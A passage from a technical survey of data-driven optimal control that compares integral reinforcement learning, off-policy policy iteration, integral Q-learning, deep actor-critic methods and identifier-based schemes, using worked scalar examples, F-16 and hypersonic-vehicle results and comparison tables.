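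One could also measure $dx/dt$ directly instead of using the formula. In *Integral Q-Learning & Explorized Policy Iteration for Adaptive Optimal Control*, Lee, Park and Choi credit Murray, Cox and colleagues with such a method in 2002. But differentiating a sensor signal amplifies its noise, and the integral form avoids the derivative.

The scalar plant shows the evaluation step at work. Let it start at $x(0) = 1$ under gain 2, and let $T = 0.1$. The state decays as $e^{-t}$, so $x^2$ falls from 1 to 0.8187, a drop of 0.1813. Cost accumulates at the rate $5x^2$ and reaches 0.4532. With the single basis function $x^2$, the critic's weight is

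$$w = \frac{0.4532}{0.1813} = 2.5,$$

the true value. Kleinman's formula gives the same number but needs $a$ to do it. If the plant's $a$ were actually 0.5, the two measurements would be 0.4320 and 0.2592, and their ratio would be 1.667, which is again correct. Nobody would have to notice that $a$ had changed.

The controller can compute the accumulated cost from the measured state and command, because the designer chose $Q$ and $R$. Vrabie and Lewis do this with an extra state variable whose rate of change is $c$. Each interval gives one linear equation in the critic's weights, so the controller records at least as many intervals as there are weights and solves for them by least squares. Vrabie and Lewis prove that if the basis functions are linearly independent, some $T$ makes the equations solvable, but they leave the choice of $T$ to later work. They assume that the basis functions can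 represent the cost exactly.

The control law stays fixed while the data accumulate, then changes in a single step. The critic stops changing the law once two successive evaluations differ by less than a chosen threshold, and starts again if a later evaluation differs by more. The controller can therefore respond to an unannounced change in the drift.

### The F-16 without its drift

Vamvoudakis combined the integral equation with synchronous learning, in which the critic and actor adapt continuously. The critic's law keeps its earlier form, with the measured change $\Delta\phi = \phi(x(t)) - \phi(x(t-T))$ in place of $\sigma$:

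$$\frac{d\hat W_c}{dt} = -a_1\frac{\Delta\phi}{(1+\Delta\phi^\top\Delta\phi)^2}\left[\Delta\phi^\top\hat W_c + \int_{t-T}^{t}c(x,u)\,d\tau\right].$$

The actor's update law changes in the same way, so $f$ drops out of it too. Vamvoudakis states a boundedness theorem like the one for known dynamics. The proof is very short and refers back to the earlier one, although the update now depends on the state $T$ seconds ago as well as the current state.

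He then repeated the F-16 simulation with $T = 0.01$ seconds and small probing noise on the input.

| Entry of $P$ | Optimal | Integral critic after 250 s | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P_{11}$ | 1.4245 | 1.4279 | 0.2% |
| $P_{12}$ | 1.1682 | 1.0193 | 12.7% |
| $P_{13}$ | −0.1352 | −0.1473 | 9.0% |
| $P_{22}$ | 1.4349 | 1.4462 | 0.8% |
| $P_{23}$ | −0.1501 | −0.1376 | 8.3% |
| $P_{33}$ | 0.4329 | 0.4330 | 0.02% |

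The worst entry, $P_{12}$, does not affect the optimal gain, which is the third row of $P$ because the F-16's input acts directly only on the elevator. $P_{13}$ and $P_{23}$ do appear in the gain, with errors of 8 to 9 per cent, but a control law built from the learned third row has a cost at most about 0.03 per cent above the optimum from any starting state. The extra cost is the integral of the squared difference between the two commands, and that difference is small compared with the state. The run therefore produced a near-optimal controller but a rather less accurate estimate of its cost.

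The integral run took 250 seconds and the drift-evaluating run took 800, but they stopped at different accuracies, so the times do not show that the integral method is faster. The drift-evaluating run ended with every weight within 1.5 per cent of the optimum. The tuning must also have been very different. Over 0.01 seconds, $\Delta\phi$ is about a hundredth of $\sigma$, and the accumulated cost is about a hundredth of the cost rate, so with equal learning rates and small signals the integral critic would learn some ten thousand times more slowly. Vamvoudakis does not give the learning rates or the size of the noise for the integral run, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of its settings. Two of the learned weights, 1.4279 and 1.4462, also match those of the 800-second run to four decimal places, which is surprising for separate runs of different algorithms.

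The nonlinear example is a better test of the critic because the basis includes functions that do not appear in the optimal cost. Vamvoudakis built a plant whose optimal cost is $\tfrac14x_1^4 + \tfrac12x_2^2$ and gave the critic the basis functions $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$, $x_1^4$ and $x_2^4$. After 80 seconds, their weights were 0.0033, 0.4967, 0.2405 and 0.0153, compared with true values of 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

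### Why the actor still needs the input dynamics

The improvement step still contains the input coefficient $g$, and more data from the same control law would not remove the need to know it. Consider two scalar plants, $dx/dt = x + u$ and $dx/dt = 3x + 2u$. Under the law $u = -2x$, both obey $dx/dt = -x$, so they produce identical recordings and have the same cost, 2.5 from a starting state of 1. But the improved gain is $2.5g$, which is 2.5 for the first plant and 5 for the second. As long as the command is a fixed multiple of the state, its effect cannot be separated from that of the drift using the data.

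One remedy is to estimate $g$. In *Simultaneous Identification and Optimal Tracking Control of Unknown Continuous Time Nonlinear System*, Mishra and Ghosh (2021) run an identifier alongside an integral critic. The identifier estimates both the drift $f$ and $g$, but the controller uses only the estimate of $g$, so errors in the drift estimate do not enter the critic's equation. Most schemes with identifiers use both estimates, so errors in either can affect them.

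The other remedy is to let the command depart from the law while the plant is running.

### Off-policy policy iteration

*Computational adaptive optimal control for continuous-time linear systems with completely unknown dynamics* (Jiang and Jiang, 2012) shows how to solve the linear-quadratic problem without knowing $A$ or $B$. The method is a form of off-policy learning, which evaluates one control law using data gathered while another was running. *Data-Driven Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Wu, Zhu and Su, 2026) restates the derivation.

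Let $u$ be the command that actually ran and $K_k$ the gain under evaluation. Adding and subtracting $BK_kx$ gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (A-BK_k)x + B(u+K_kx).$$

The last bracket is the amount by which the actual command differed from the one that $K_k$ would have given. Now differentiate $x^\top P_kx$ along the recorded trajectory, where $P_k$ is the cost matrix of $K_k$. Kleinman's evaluation equation replaces every term containing $A - BK_k$ with the known matrix $Q + K_k^\top RK_k$. Only one unknown product remains, $B^\top P_k$, and by the improvement step this equals $RK_{k+1}$. Integrating over an interval gives

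$$x^\top P_kx\,\Big|_t^{t+T} = -\int_t^{t+T}x^\top\big(Q+K_k^\top RK_k\big)x\,d\tau + 2\int_t^{t+T}(u+K_kx)^\top R\,K_{k+1}\,x\,d\tau.$$

The unknowns $P_k$ and $K_{k+1}$ both appear linearly. The matrix $B$ appears only within $K_{k+1}$, which the algorithm has to find anyway, so solving one least-squares problem performs both evaluation and improvement using only data. If $u$ always equals $-K_kx$, the last integral vanishes and the data contain no information about $K_{k+1}$, the same ambiguity as with the two scalar plants. The input therefore needs some exploration added to the control law.

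Two short recordings are enough for the scalar plant. The first is the one above, 0.1 seconds under $u = -2x$, which gives $p = 2.5$. For the next 0.1 seconds, add 1 to the command. The state now rises from 0.9048 to 0.9139 instead of falling, and the equation becomes

$$0.0165\,p = -0.4135 + 0.1819\,k_{\text{next}}.$$

With $p = 2.5$, the next gain is also 2.5, as it should be. The same recordings can then evaluate gain 2.5, which has never run on the plant. They give 2.417 for both the cost and the next gain, exactly as Kleinman's iteration did with known dynamics. A further pass gives the optimum to five decimal places. With perfect measurements, a fifth of a second of data is enough to find the optimal gain of an unstable plant without knowing either of its coefficients. (Real measurements are noisy, and a later section covers what that does to the regression.)

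Using measured data in place of the drift makes the regression larger. A symmetric cost matrix for $n$ state variables has $n(n+1)/2$ separate entries, and a gain for $m$ inputs has $mn$ more.

| Plant | Cost only, $g$ known | Cost and next gain |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 model: 3 states, 1 input | 6 | 9 |
| Power system in Lee and colleagues' simulation: 4 states, 1 input | 10 | 14 |
| A machine with 12 states and 4 inputs | 78 | 126 |

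The recordings must determine all of these unknowns, so the controller needs at least that many intervals, with enough variety among them.

Wu and colleagues reduce the unknowns in the repeated regression to the $mn$ entries of the gain. They combine the equations from different intervals so that the net change in every product $x_ix_j$ is zero and the terms containing the cost matrix cancel exactly. In the scalar example, $x^2$ fell by 0.1813 in the first recording and rose by 0.0165 in the second, so adding about eleven times the second equation to the first eliminates $p$. The resulting equation gives the next gain, 2.5, directly.

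On the F-16 plant, this would cut the unknowns from nine to three, but not necessarily the amount of data needed. If the recorded changes vary in all six possible directions, cancelling the cost terms takes equations from six intervals and finding the gain takes three more intervals, so the total is still nine. The method saves data when the recordings can determine the gain but not the cost matrix. It still needs a stabilising gain at the start.

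*Global Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2014) also uses measured data in place of the drift, for nonlinear plants described by polynomials. The unknowns are the coefficients of a polynomial cost and a polynomial control law. The controller adds an exploration signal to the current law until it has collected enough data to determine them all. A sum-of-squares program, an optimisation that constrains chosen polynomials to be nonnegative, then finds the cost and the improved law together.

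Mishra and Ghosh object that the exploration phase makes off-policy methods unsuitable for machines with fast dynamics, such as aircraft, and that the final control law cannot adjust to a sudden change in mass. The second objection applies to any controller that stops learning. The first seems more serious, because exploration means deliberately sending commands that differ from the control law's output.

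### Integral Q-learning

Lee and colleagues reached almost the same equation by another route. Q-learning is a family of reinforcement learning methods in which the critic scores a state and an action together, so that the controller can compare actions without a model. (The score is conventionally written $Q(x,u)$, with two arguments, and has nothing to do with the state penalty $Q(x)$.)

Their derivation treats the command as an extra state variable, with its own dynamics $\varepsilon\,du/dt = v$. The new input $v$ controls how fast $u$ changes. The enlarged plant still has unknown parts, but its input matrix is known by construction, because the designer chose $\varepsilon$. Integral policy iteration therefore applies to it without any knowledge of $B$. Letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero removes the artificial dynamics and leaves

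$$x^\top H_{11}x\,\Big|_{t} + 2\int_t^{t+T}x^\top H_{12}\,w\,d\tau = \int_t^{t+T}c(x,-K_ix)\,d\tau + x^\top H_{11}x\,\Big|_{t+T},$$

where $w$ is a known exploration signal added to the command. The next gain is $R^{-1}H_{12}^\top$.

With $H_{11} = P$ and $H_{12} = PB$, this is the off-policy equation for the special case $u = -K_ix + w$, so both methods have the same number of unknowns. Integral Q-learning gathers new data under each improved law, whereas the off-policy method can reuse a single batch for every iteration. Gathering new data each time takes longer, but each batch comes from a better controller than the last.

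Dividing out $P$ gives $B = H_{11}^{-1}H_{12}$. The method therefore identifies the input dynamics after a single iteration, although it does not need to know them in advance. Lee and colleagues suggest then using this $B$ in a simpler algorithm that requires it but has fewer unknowns.

They tested both on a simulated power system with four state variables. With $T = 0.05$ seconds, integral Q-learning needed 14 intervals, or 0.7 seconds, for each update, and its gain had converged after 6.3 seconds. Switching to the simpler algorithm after the first update reduced the number of unknowns to ten. The simulation started at the target, where ordinary integral policy iteration could not have learned anything because the state would never have moved.

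### Deep actor-critics in discrete time

Most model-free actor-critics in robotics work in discrete time and use neural networks for both the actor and the critic. They learn from transitions $(x, u, c, x^+)$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ the action, $c$ now the cost of one time step, and $x^+$ the next measured state. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) divides the widely used algorithms into off-policy actor-critics, such as soft actor-critic, and on-policy policy-gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimisation.

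Deep deterministic policy gradient, or DDPG, is the simplest of the off-policy algorithms. Its critic $Q_w(x,u)$ estimates the cost of taking action $u$ now and following the actor $\mu_\theta$ afterwards. Each update reduces the squared difference between $Q_w(x,u)$ and a target:

$$y = c + \gamma\,Q_{\bar w}\big(x^+,\mu_\theta(x^+)\big).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives less weight to distant costs, and $\bar w$ is a slowly changing copy of the critic's weights that keeps the target steady. Apart from the discount and the action argument, this is the integral Bellman equation with an interval of one time step. Vrabie and Lewis likewise compare their critic's error to the temporal-difference error of reinforcement learning. The sampled $x^+$ already includes the effects of both the drift and the input dynamics, so the critic needs no formula for either.

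The actor moves its weights in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate:

$$\frac{\partial Q_w}{\partial\theta} = \frac{\partial Q_w}{\partial u}\cdot\frac{\partial\mu_\theta}{\partial\theta}.$$

DDPG needs no model for this step, unlike Werbos's backpropagated design, because its critic takes the action as an input, as in Jameson's model-free version. Instead, the critic has to learn the effect of $g$ from examples in which different actions were taken in similar states.

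Soft actor-critic replaces the fixed action with a random one, drawn from a distribution $\pi_\theta(u\mid x)$, and rewards the actor for remaining unpredictable. In terms of cost, its target is

$$y = c + \gamma\big[Q_{\bar w}(x^+,u^+) + \alpha\log\pi_\theta(u^+\mid x^+)\big],$$

where $u^+$ is a fresh sample from the actor and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. The actor minimises the average of $Q_w(x,u) + \alpha\log\pi_\theta(u\mid x)$. The usual version trains two critics and believes the more pessimistic one, because an actor tends to exploit any action whose cost its critic underestimates. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) chooses soft actor-critic for robots because methods that choose from a list of discrete actions scale poorly when the commands are continuous.

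Proximal policy optimisation takes a different route. The probability of a whole recorded trajectory is a product of the actor's probabilities and the plant's, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p = \sum_t\log\pi_\theta(u_t\mid x_t) + \sum_t\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,u_t) + \text{const}.$$

Only the first sum depends on $\theta$. When the algorithm differentiates with respect to the actor's weights, the plant's dynamics disappear. It can then raise the probability of actions that turned out cheaper than expected and lower that of actions that turned out dearer, without knowing how any action affected the state. The critic estimates $V(x)$ and supplies the expectation. Over a single step, the saving is $\hat A = V(x) - c - \gamma V(x^+)$, though implementations usually combine several steps. The actor then maximises the average of

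$$\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(u\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u\mid x)}.$$

PPO's clipping removes the incentive to move the new control law far from the one that gathered the data. After a few updates, the data no longer matches the current law closely enough, and the algorithm has to collect more. DDPG and soft actor-critic can keep learning from old transitions because their critics estimate the value of the recorded action, whichever law chose it.

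None of these algorithms has a guarantee comparable to Kleinman's. Their critics are nonlinear in the weights, and each update takes a small gradient step instead of solving for the exact cost.

### What changes when the time step is short

The action-dependent critic has a weakness that shows up when the controller runs fast. Over a time step $h$, the cost of one action followed by the usual law is approximately

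$$Q(x,u) \approx V(x) + h\,A(x,u), \qquad A(x,u) = c(x,u) + \nabla V(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big),$$

where $c(x,u)$ is a cost rate again. $A$ is the advantage rate, the extra cost per second of choosing $u$ instead of the usual action. As $h$ shrinks, $Q$ tends to $V$ and the information about which action is better fades away, a problem that *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* also describes.

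For the scalar plant at $x = 1$, with gain 2 as the usual law, $A = (u+2)(u+3)$. It is zero at the usual action, $-2$, and lowest at $-2.5$, the action that Kleinman's improvement step would choose. Choosing $-2.5$ lowers the cost by only 0.25 per second. At ten updates a second, the two actions differ by about 0.025 in a total cost of 2.5, or 1 per cent. At a hundred updates a second, they differ by 0.1 per cent, which a neural network could easily fail to capture.

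Continuous-time algorithms respond by learning the advantage rate separately. Cheng, Guo and Zhang (2025), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State*, train one network for $V$ and another, $\bar q$, for the advantage. They define $q(x,u) = \bar q(x,u) - \bar q(x,\mu(x))$, which makes the advantage of the usual action exactly zero. Leaving out the discount, the networks together minimise the average of

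$$\Big(V(x_t) - \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\big[c_{t+lh} - q(x_{t+lh},u_{t+lh})\big]h - V(x_{t+Lh})\Big)^2$$

over recorded stretches of $L$ steps. Subtracting $q$ corrects for the recorded actions that differed from the usual ones. The term containing $u + K_kx$ does the same job in off-policy policy iteration, so the method can also learn from old data.

The number of steps $L$ matters because the plants Cheng and colleagues study are subject to continual random disturbance. Over one step of length $h$, a disturbance changes the state by an amount proportional to $\sqrt h$, while the useful change is proportional to $h$. Dividing by $h$ keeps the useful part at a fixed size but gives the gradient a variance proportional to $1/h$. They prove that this happens with one-step updates, and that the variance stays bounded if the duration $Lh$ stays fixed as $h$ shrinks. This is a reason to separate the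 learning interval from the control interval, as integral reinforcement learning does with $T$. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm converged faster and more stably than methods with random actors, across a range of time steps and noise levels.

Other papers aim to avoid training two networks together. *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026) aims for policy iteration from a single batch of data, using one critic that scores states and actions and still ranks actions when time steps are short. *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) constructs actor-critic methods that learn from discrete observations but preserve the continuous-time dynamics, and proves convergence results for its policy-gradient framework. The actor's update may differ little in form from its discrete-time version,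 as *From Ticks to Flows* (2026) shows for one state variable and one deterministic action.

### What each scheme must know

An update without $f$ and $g$ still has two requirements, one of which is a stabilising first policy. Wu and Zhu compare their own method of avoiding this requirement with several others. A controller can begin with value iteration and switch to policy iteration once it reaches a stabilising gain. It can also add a bias to the evaluation equation, so that it evaluates an artificially stabilised plant, or start from such a plant and gradually change it into the real one. These methods need extra settings, such as a step size, a switching rule or the size of the bias. Deep actor-critics usually avoid the mathematical problem of an unstable first policy by training in episodes of limited length, but this does not protect the machine from that policy.

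It is less clear whether synchronous methods need an initial control law that stabilises the system. Vamvoudakis does not list one among the conditions of his theorems, but Mishra and Ghosh say the integral version needs one. They remove the requirement in their own method by adding a stabilising term to the critic's update law.

The other requirement is a measurement of every state variable. Jiang and Jiang partly relax it in *Robust Approximate Dynamic Programming and Global Stabilization with Nonlinear Dynamic Uncertainties* by allowing a fully measured linear plant to interact with a second system whose state, order and dynamics are all unknown. *Data-Enabled Policy and Value Iteration for Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Output Feedback Control* (2026) instead builds a larger substitute state, with $(m+2)n$ entries, from inputs and outputs. For the F-16 model, the substitute would have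 nine entries instead of three, and a quadratic critic would have 45 weights instead of six.

| Scheme | $f$ | $g$ | Stabilising first policy | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous policy iteration (Vamvoudakis) | Yes | Yes | Not a stated condition | Yes |
| Integral policy iteration (Vrabie and Lewis) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Synchronous integral learning (Vamvoudakis) | No | Yes | Not a stated condition | Yes |
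| Integral critic with an identifier (Mishra and Ghosh) | No | Estimated | No | Yes |
| Off-policy policy iteration (Jiang and Jiang) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Critic-free policy iteration (Wu and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Integral Q-learning (Lee and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Policy iteration with a finite-horizon start (Wu and Zhu) | No | No | No | Yes |
| DDPG, soft actor-critic, proximal policy optimisation | No | No | No | Yes, or observations that stand in for it |
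| Continuous-time DDPG (Cheng and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes |

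## Estimating the dynamics while the controller runs

An integral critic learns only from recorded motion of the plant. A controller can also use those recordings to fit a formula for the drift $f$. Its critic and actor then follow the drift-evaluating updates described earlier, with the estimate $\hat f$ in place of $f$. Errors in $\hat f$ affect these updates, a problem the integral critic avoids, but the controller can compute a Bellman error at any state, including states the plant has never reached.

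### The actor-critic-identifier

Bhasin, Kamalapurkar and colleagues (2013), in *A Novel Actor-Critic-Identifier Architecture for Approximate Optimal Control of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, added an identifier to a synchronous actor-critic, so that all three components adapt at the same time. The identifier receives the measured state $x$ and the command $u$, and runs a mathematical copy of the plant alongside the real one:

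$$\frac{d\hat x}{dt} = \hat f + g(x)u + \text{a correction that depends on } x-\hat x.$$

It returns $d\hat x/dt$, an estimate of how fast the state is changing. The critic uses this estimate where the known-model version used $f(x)+g(x)u$:

$$\hat e = Q(x) + u^\top R\,u + \hat W_c^\top\nabla\phi(x)\,\frac{d\hat x}{dt}.$$

A neural network supplies $\hat f$, but the designer must still know $g$. Bhasin and colleagues proved that the closed loop is uniformly ultimately bounded if the signals are persistently exciting, and they tested the design in simulation.

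The correction term can make the estimated rate of change accurate at the current state even if the network is wrong about every other state. In an extreme case, when a pendulum is balanced motionless at the top, the identifier can match its motion perfectly without having learned anything about gravity or friction. Such an identifier helps the critic along the plant's actual path, but its predictions elsewhere may be inaccurate.

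To predict elsewhere, the identifier has to estimate the drift function itself. In *Concurrent learning-based approximate optimal regulation*, Kamalapurkar, Walters and Dixon (2013) assume that the designer knows the form of the drift but not its coefficients. They write $f(x) = Y(x)\,b$, where $Y$ contains known functions and $b$ contains unknown constants. For the pendulum, $Y$ might contain $\sin\theta$ and $\omega$, with coefficients for gravity and hinge friction. They also assume that $g$ is known, so the method can handle unknown hinge friction but not an unknown rod length, which affects both $f$ and $g$.

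With $\tilde b = b-\hat b$ for the error in the coefficients, the Bellman error that the controller computes is

$$\hat e = -\hat\sigma^\top\tilde W_c \;-\; W^\top\nabla\phi(x)\,Y(x)\,\tilde b \;+\; \tfrac14\tilde W_a^\top D(x)\tilde W_a \;+\; \text{approximation terms},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the regressor computed from the estimated drift. The critic's error, the identifier's error and the actor's error all contribute to the same number. The critic can therefore cancel an error in the drift by moving its own weights away from the correct values.

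On the scalar plant with gain 2 and an estimate $\hat a$ of the drift coefficient, the computed Bellman error is $[5-2w(2-\hat a)]x^2$. This is zero at the correct weight, $w = 2.5$, when $\hat a$ is 1, but at $w \approx 2.78$ when $\hat a$ is 1.1 and at $w \approx 2.27$ when $\hat a$ is 0.9. The critic can therefore reach zero Bellman error with a wrong drift estimate, so a small Bellman error is no evidence that the estimate is right.

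### Stored data and the eigenvalue test

An ordinary adaptive identifier corrects its coefficients from the current measurement, so it needs persistent excitation for the coefficients to converge. Concurrent learning also uses recorded measurements. Girish Chowdhary and Eric Johnson developed it for adaptive control and reported a flight test in 2011, before Kamalapurkar and colleagues combined it with an actor-critic. The identifier's update is

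$$\frac{d\hat b}{dt} = \Gamma\,Y(x)^\top(x-\hat x) + \Gamma k\sum_{j=1}^{M}Y_j^\top\big(\dot x_j - g_ju_j - Y_j\hat b\big).$$

The first term uses the current state. The sum runs over $M$ stored records, each with a state, a command and a rate of change $\dot x_j$. If the records are accurate, the bracket equals $Y_j\tilde b$, the part of the recorded rate of change that the current coefficients do not predict. Each record therefore keeps correcting the coefficients after the plant has left the recorded state.

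The records determine all the coefficients if the matrix $\sum_j Y_j^\top Y_j$ has full rank, meaning its smallest eigenvalue is above zero. This eigenvalue measures how much information the data contain about the combination of coefficients they cover worst. Kamalapurkar and colleagues prove that the coefficient error decays exponentially when the matrix has full rank, and the eigenvalue limits the guaranteed rate of decay.

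If the drift is $b_1x + b_2x^3$, a record taken at $x=1$ determines only the sum $b_1+b_2$, and repeating it a thousand times leaves the smallest eigenvalue at zero. Adding one record at $x=0.5$ raises the smallest eigenvalue to 0.064, so the data determine both coefficients. If the second record is taken at $x=0.9$ instead, the eigenvalue is 0.0088. The rank test still passes, but convergence in the worst direction is about seven times slower for the same gains, and measurement noise causes larger errors in the estimates.

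A run that starts at 1 and settles towards zero passes through both 1 and 0.5, so it may provide enough data without any probing. Persistence of excitation depends on the plant's future motion, but a computer can check the eigenvalue condition from data already recorded. An engineer can therefore stop collecting data once the eigenvalue passes a chosen threshold.

The stored records must include rates of change, which few sensors measure directly. Because the controller uses past data, it can estimate these rates by smoothing the signal with measurements from before and after each instant. If some error in the rates remains, the estimated coefficients stay within a bounded region around their true values.

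### Bellman errors at states the plant has not visited

Once it has an estimate of the drift, the controller can choose $N$ states $x_i$, work out what the current actor would do at each, and compute the resulting Bellman errors $\hat e_i$. Control papers call this Bellman-error extrapolation. The critic then learns from the current state and the chosen states together:

$$\frac{d\hat W_c}{dt} = -\eta_1\Gamma_c\frac{\hat\sigma}{\rho}\,\hat e \;-\; \frac{\eta_2}{N}\Gamma_c\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat\sigma_i}{\rho_i}\,\hat e_i.$$

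The divisors $\rho$ and $\rho_i$ normalise the steps, and $\Gamma_c$ is a matrix of learning rates.

The Bellman error can be computed from the cost function, the critic, the actor and the model, without measuring any motion. The identifier's error is the difference between a predicted and a measured motion, so the identifier's data cannot be chosen as freely.

On the scalar plant under gain 2, the drift-evaluating critic got only 18 per cent of the way to the correct weight. If the same learning rule, with a learning rate of 1 and an exact model, instead evaluates its Bellman error at $x=1$ throughout, the weight error shrinks at a constant 16 per cent per second. After 20 seconds the critic has covered 96 per cent of the distance, and it keeps improving while the real plant is at rest.

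With several weights, the chosen states must provide information about every direction in weight space. This requires the smallest eigenvalue of $\sum_i\hat\sigma_i\hat\sigma_i^\top/\rho_i$ to stay above a positive bound. The controller can calculate this eigenvalue at any moment. A check on stored drift data remains valid afterward, but this one may not, because each regressor $\hat\sigma_i$ depends on the current drift estimate and the current actor, which are still changing. Kamalapurkar and colleagues acknowledge that the condition cannot be guaranteed in advance, and suggest choosing many more states than critic weights.

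Using more states does not always help. On the scalar plant, the estimated closed loop moves at the rate $(\hat a-k)x$. If the actor's gain $k$ equals $\hat a$, this rate is zero at every state, so every regressor is zero however many states the designer picks. An actor that starts at zero gain and adapts continuously towards the optimum of 2.414 must pass through $k=\hat a$. The theorem requires the condition at all times, so on this plant the actor effectively has to start on the stabilising side.

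Under their assumptions, Kamalapurkar and colleagues prove that the state, the coefficient error and the actor and critic errors are uniformly ultimately bounded. The gains are as hard to choose as in Vamvoudakis's method, and here they also depend on the starting conditions. The identifier's gain must be larger when the smallest eigenvalue of the stored data is small. The paper contains no simulation or experiment.

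A more practical difficulty is that the number of chosen states can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. *Efficient model-based reinforcement learning for approximate online optimal control* (Kamalapurkar, Rosenfeld and Dixon, 2015) reduces the computation by requiring the critic to be accurate only near the current state, because the actor needs just the slope of the value function there. The method uses basis functions whose centres move with the state. The paper shows that $n+2$ of them can be enough for $n$ state variables if the region of interest is small enough. A machine with twelve state variables would then need 14 weights, compared with 78 for a full quadratic critic.

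They also replace the fixed set of chosen states with a single moving state. The model then simulates persistent excitation, so the real plant doesn't need to be excited. However, the ideal weights change whenever the plant's state changes, so the critic keeps no lasting estimate for regions the plant has left. The main proof assumes the dynamics are known exactly. They tested the method in simulations, one of which included an uncertain drift and an identifier.

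### Combining a nominal model with plant data

Engineers seldom start with nothing. An aircraft designer has a nominal model from wind-tunnel tables and physics, and expects parts of it to be wrong. Wallace and Si (2023), in *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use such a model together with recorded motion. They split the drift into a linear part and a remainder, $f(x) = Ax + w(x)$. For a gain $K_i$ with cost matrix $P_i$, the equation for a recorded interval is

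$$x^\top P_ix\,\Big|_t^{t+T} - 2\int_t^{t+T}\big(BK_ix + g(x)u + w(x)\big)^\top P_ix\,d\tau = -\int_t^{t+T}x^\top\big(Q+K_i^\top RK_i\big)x\,d\tau.$$

The matrix $A$ has dropped out, as it did in off-policy policy iteration, so the nominal model has to supply only $g$, its value $B$ at the target, and the remainder $w$. An error in $A$ therefore does no harm in itself, but an error in $g$ does. For a linear plant, $w$ is zero and the method needs no drift information. Unlike the off-policy method, it assumes the input dynamics are known, which leaves it with fewer unknowns.

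Wallace and Si call this method excitable integral reinforcement learning. It can reuse the same recorded data in every iteration, and it converges to the optimal linear controller for the plant's linearisation. It needs a stabilising gain to start from, which in their tests also came from the nominal model.

The decentralised version splits the plant into loops that affect each other only weakly, and learns a controller for each. For an aircraft, speed and flight-path angle (the angle between the direction of travel and the horizontal) are a natural choice of loops. Each loop has a much smaller regression, but its remainder includes the linear effect of the other loop, so errors in those coupling terms no longer cancel.

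Wallace and Si's other change is to vary the reference, the speed and flight-path angle that the controller tracks, as well as adding noise to the command. Most earlier methods excite the system with such noise, but a good feedback controller suppresses it. In the flight-path loop of Wallace and Si's test vehicle, the controller weakened the noise by a factor of about 20 at the most favourable frequency, and by more than 100 at very low and high frequencies. A good controller follows slow changes in its reference closely, so they reach the state almost undiminished.

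They tested the method on a simulated hypersonic vehicle at Mach 15 and 110,000 feet. Without control, a small pitch disturbance doubles in about a second. Raising the nose with the elevator briefly pushes the vehicle down before it climbs, which limits how aggressively any controller can act.

In *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Control*, Wallace and Si reviewed four earlier methods and found numerical failures. In response, their first comparison used the regression's condition number, which measures how strongly errors in the data can affect the solution.

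| Method | Excitation | Worst condition number |
|---|---|---|
| Original integral reinforcement learning | Displaced starting state | $5\times10^{17}$ |
| Excitable, whole vehicle | Noise | $7.5\times10^{6}$ |
| Excitable, whole vehicle | Noise and reference | $8.8\times10^{5}$ |
| Decentralised | Noise | 193 (speed), 19,700 (flight path) |
| Decentralised | Noise and reference | 123 (speed), 4,810 (flight path) |

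Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, so a condition number of $5\times10^{17}$ can leave none of them reliable. The first row is not fully comparable with the others because the original method recorded 25 intervals of 0.15 seconds, under four seconds of flight, while the whole-vehicle versions of the new method recorded 125 seconds. Wallace and Si say that the original method needed short intervals because it could not use noise. The later rows better isolate the effect of each change, and in them the split into loops helped more than the reference signal.

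Wallace and Si then made the nominal model inaccurate by reducing the main part of the simulated vehicle's lift coefficient by 10 or 25 per cent while the learning rule kept using the original value. They regard a 10 per cent error as normal for such vehicles and 25 per cent as severe. The table shows the response to a commanded one-degree change in flight-path angle.

| Lift error | Controller | Settling time | Overshoot |
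|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Designed from the nominal model | 9.97 s | 7.1% |
| 10% | Learned | 9.33 s | 5.3% |
| 10% | Optimal for the true vehicle | 9.16 s | 5.1% |
| 25% | Designed from the nominal model | 16.75 s | 12.4% |
| 25% | Learned | 10.28 s | 8.0% |
| 25% | Optimal for the true vehicle | 10.01 s | 7.6% |

In the flight-path loop, learning removed 89 per cent of the error in the gains with the smaller model error and 83 per cent with the larger one. The remaining error could come from the parts of the nominal model that the regression still uses. In the speed loop, learning removed more than 95 per cent of the error, but this matters little because the nominal gains were already within about 0.04 per cent of the optimum. Learning used only 90 seconds of data for the speed loop and 50 for the flight-path loop.

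### Integral performance approximation

The 2023 method produces a linear control law. Wallace and Si (2024), in *A New, Physics-Informed Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Performance Guarantees*, developed the use of reference commands further, with known dynamics. Wallace and Si (2025), in *Integral Performance Approximation for Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Control*, then let the control law be nonlinear by using the full $g(x)$ in the improvement step:

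$$\mu_{i+1}(x) = -R^{-1}g(x)^\top P_ix.$$

A nonlinear law creates extra work, because the controller would have to integrate a new control cost along the recording for every law it evaluates. The approximation in the method's name avoids this by replacing $\mu_i$ with its linear part $-K_ix$ in the cost integral only:

$$\int_t^{t+T}\big(x^\top Qx + \mu_i^\top R\mu_i\big)\,d\tau \;\approx\; \int_t^{t+T}x^\top\big(Q+K_i^\top RK_i\big)x\,d\tau.$$

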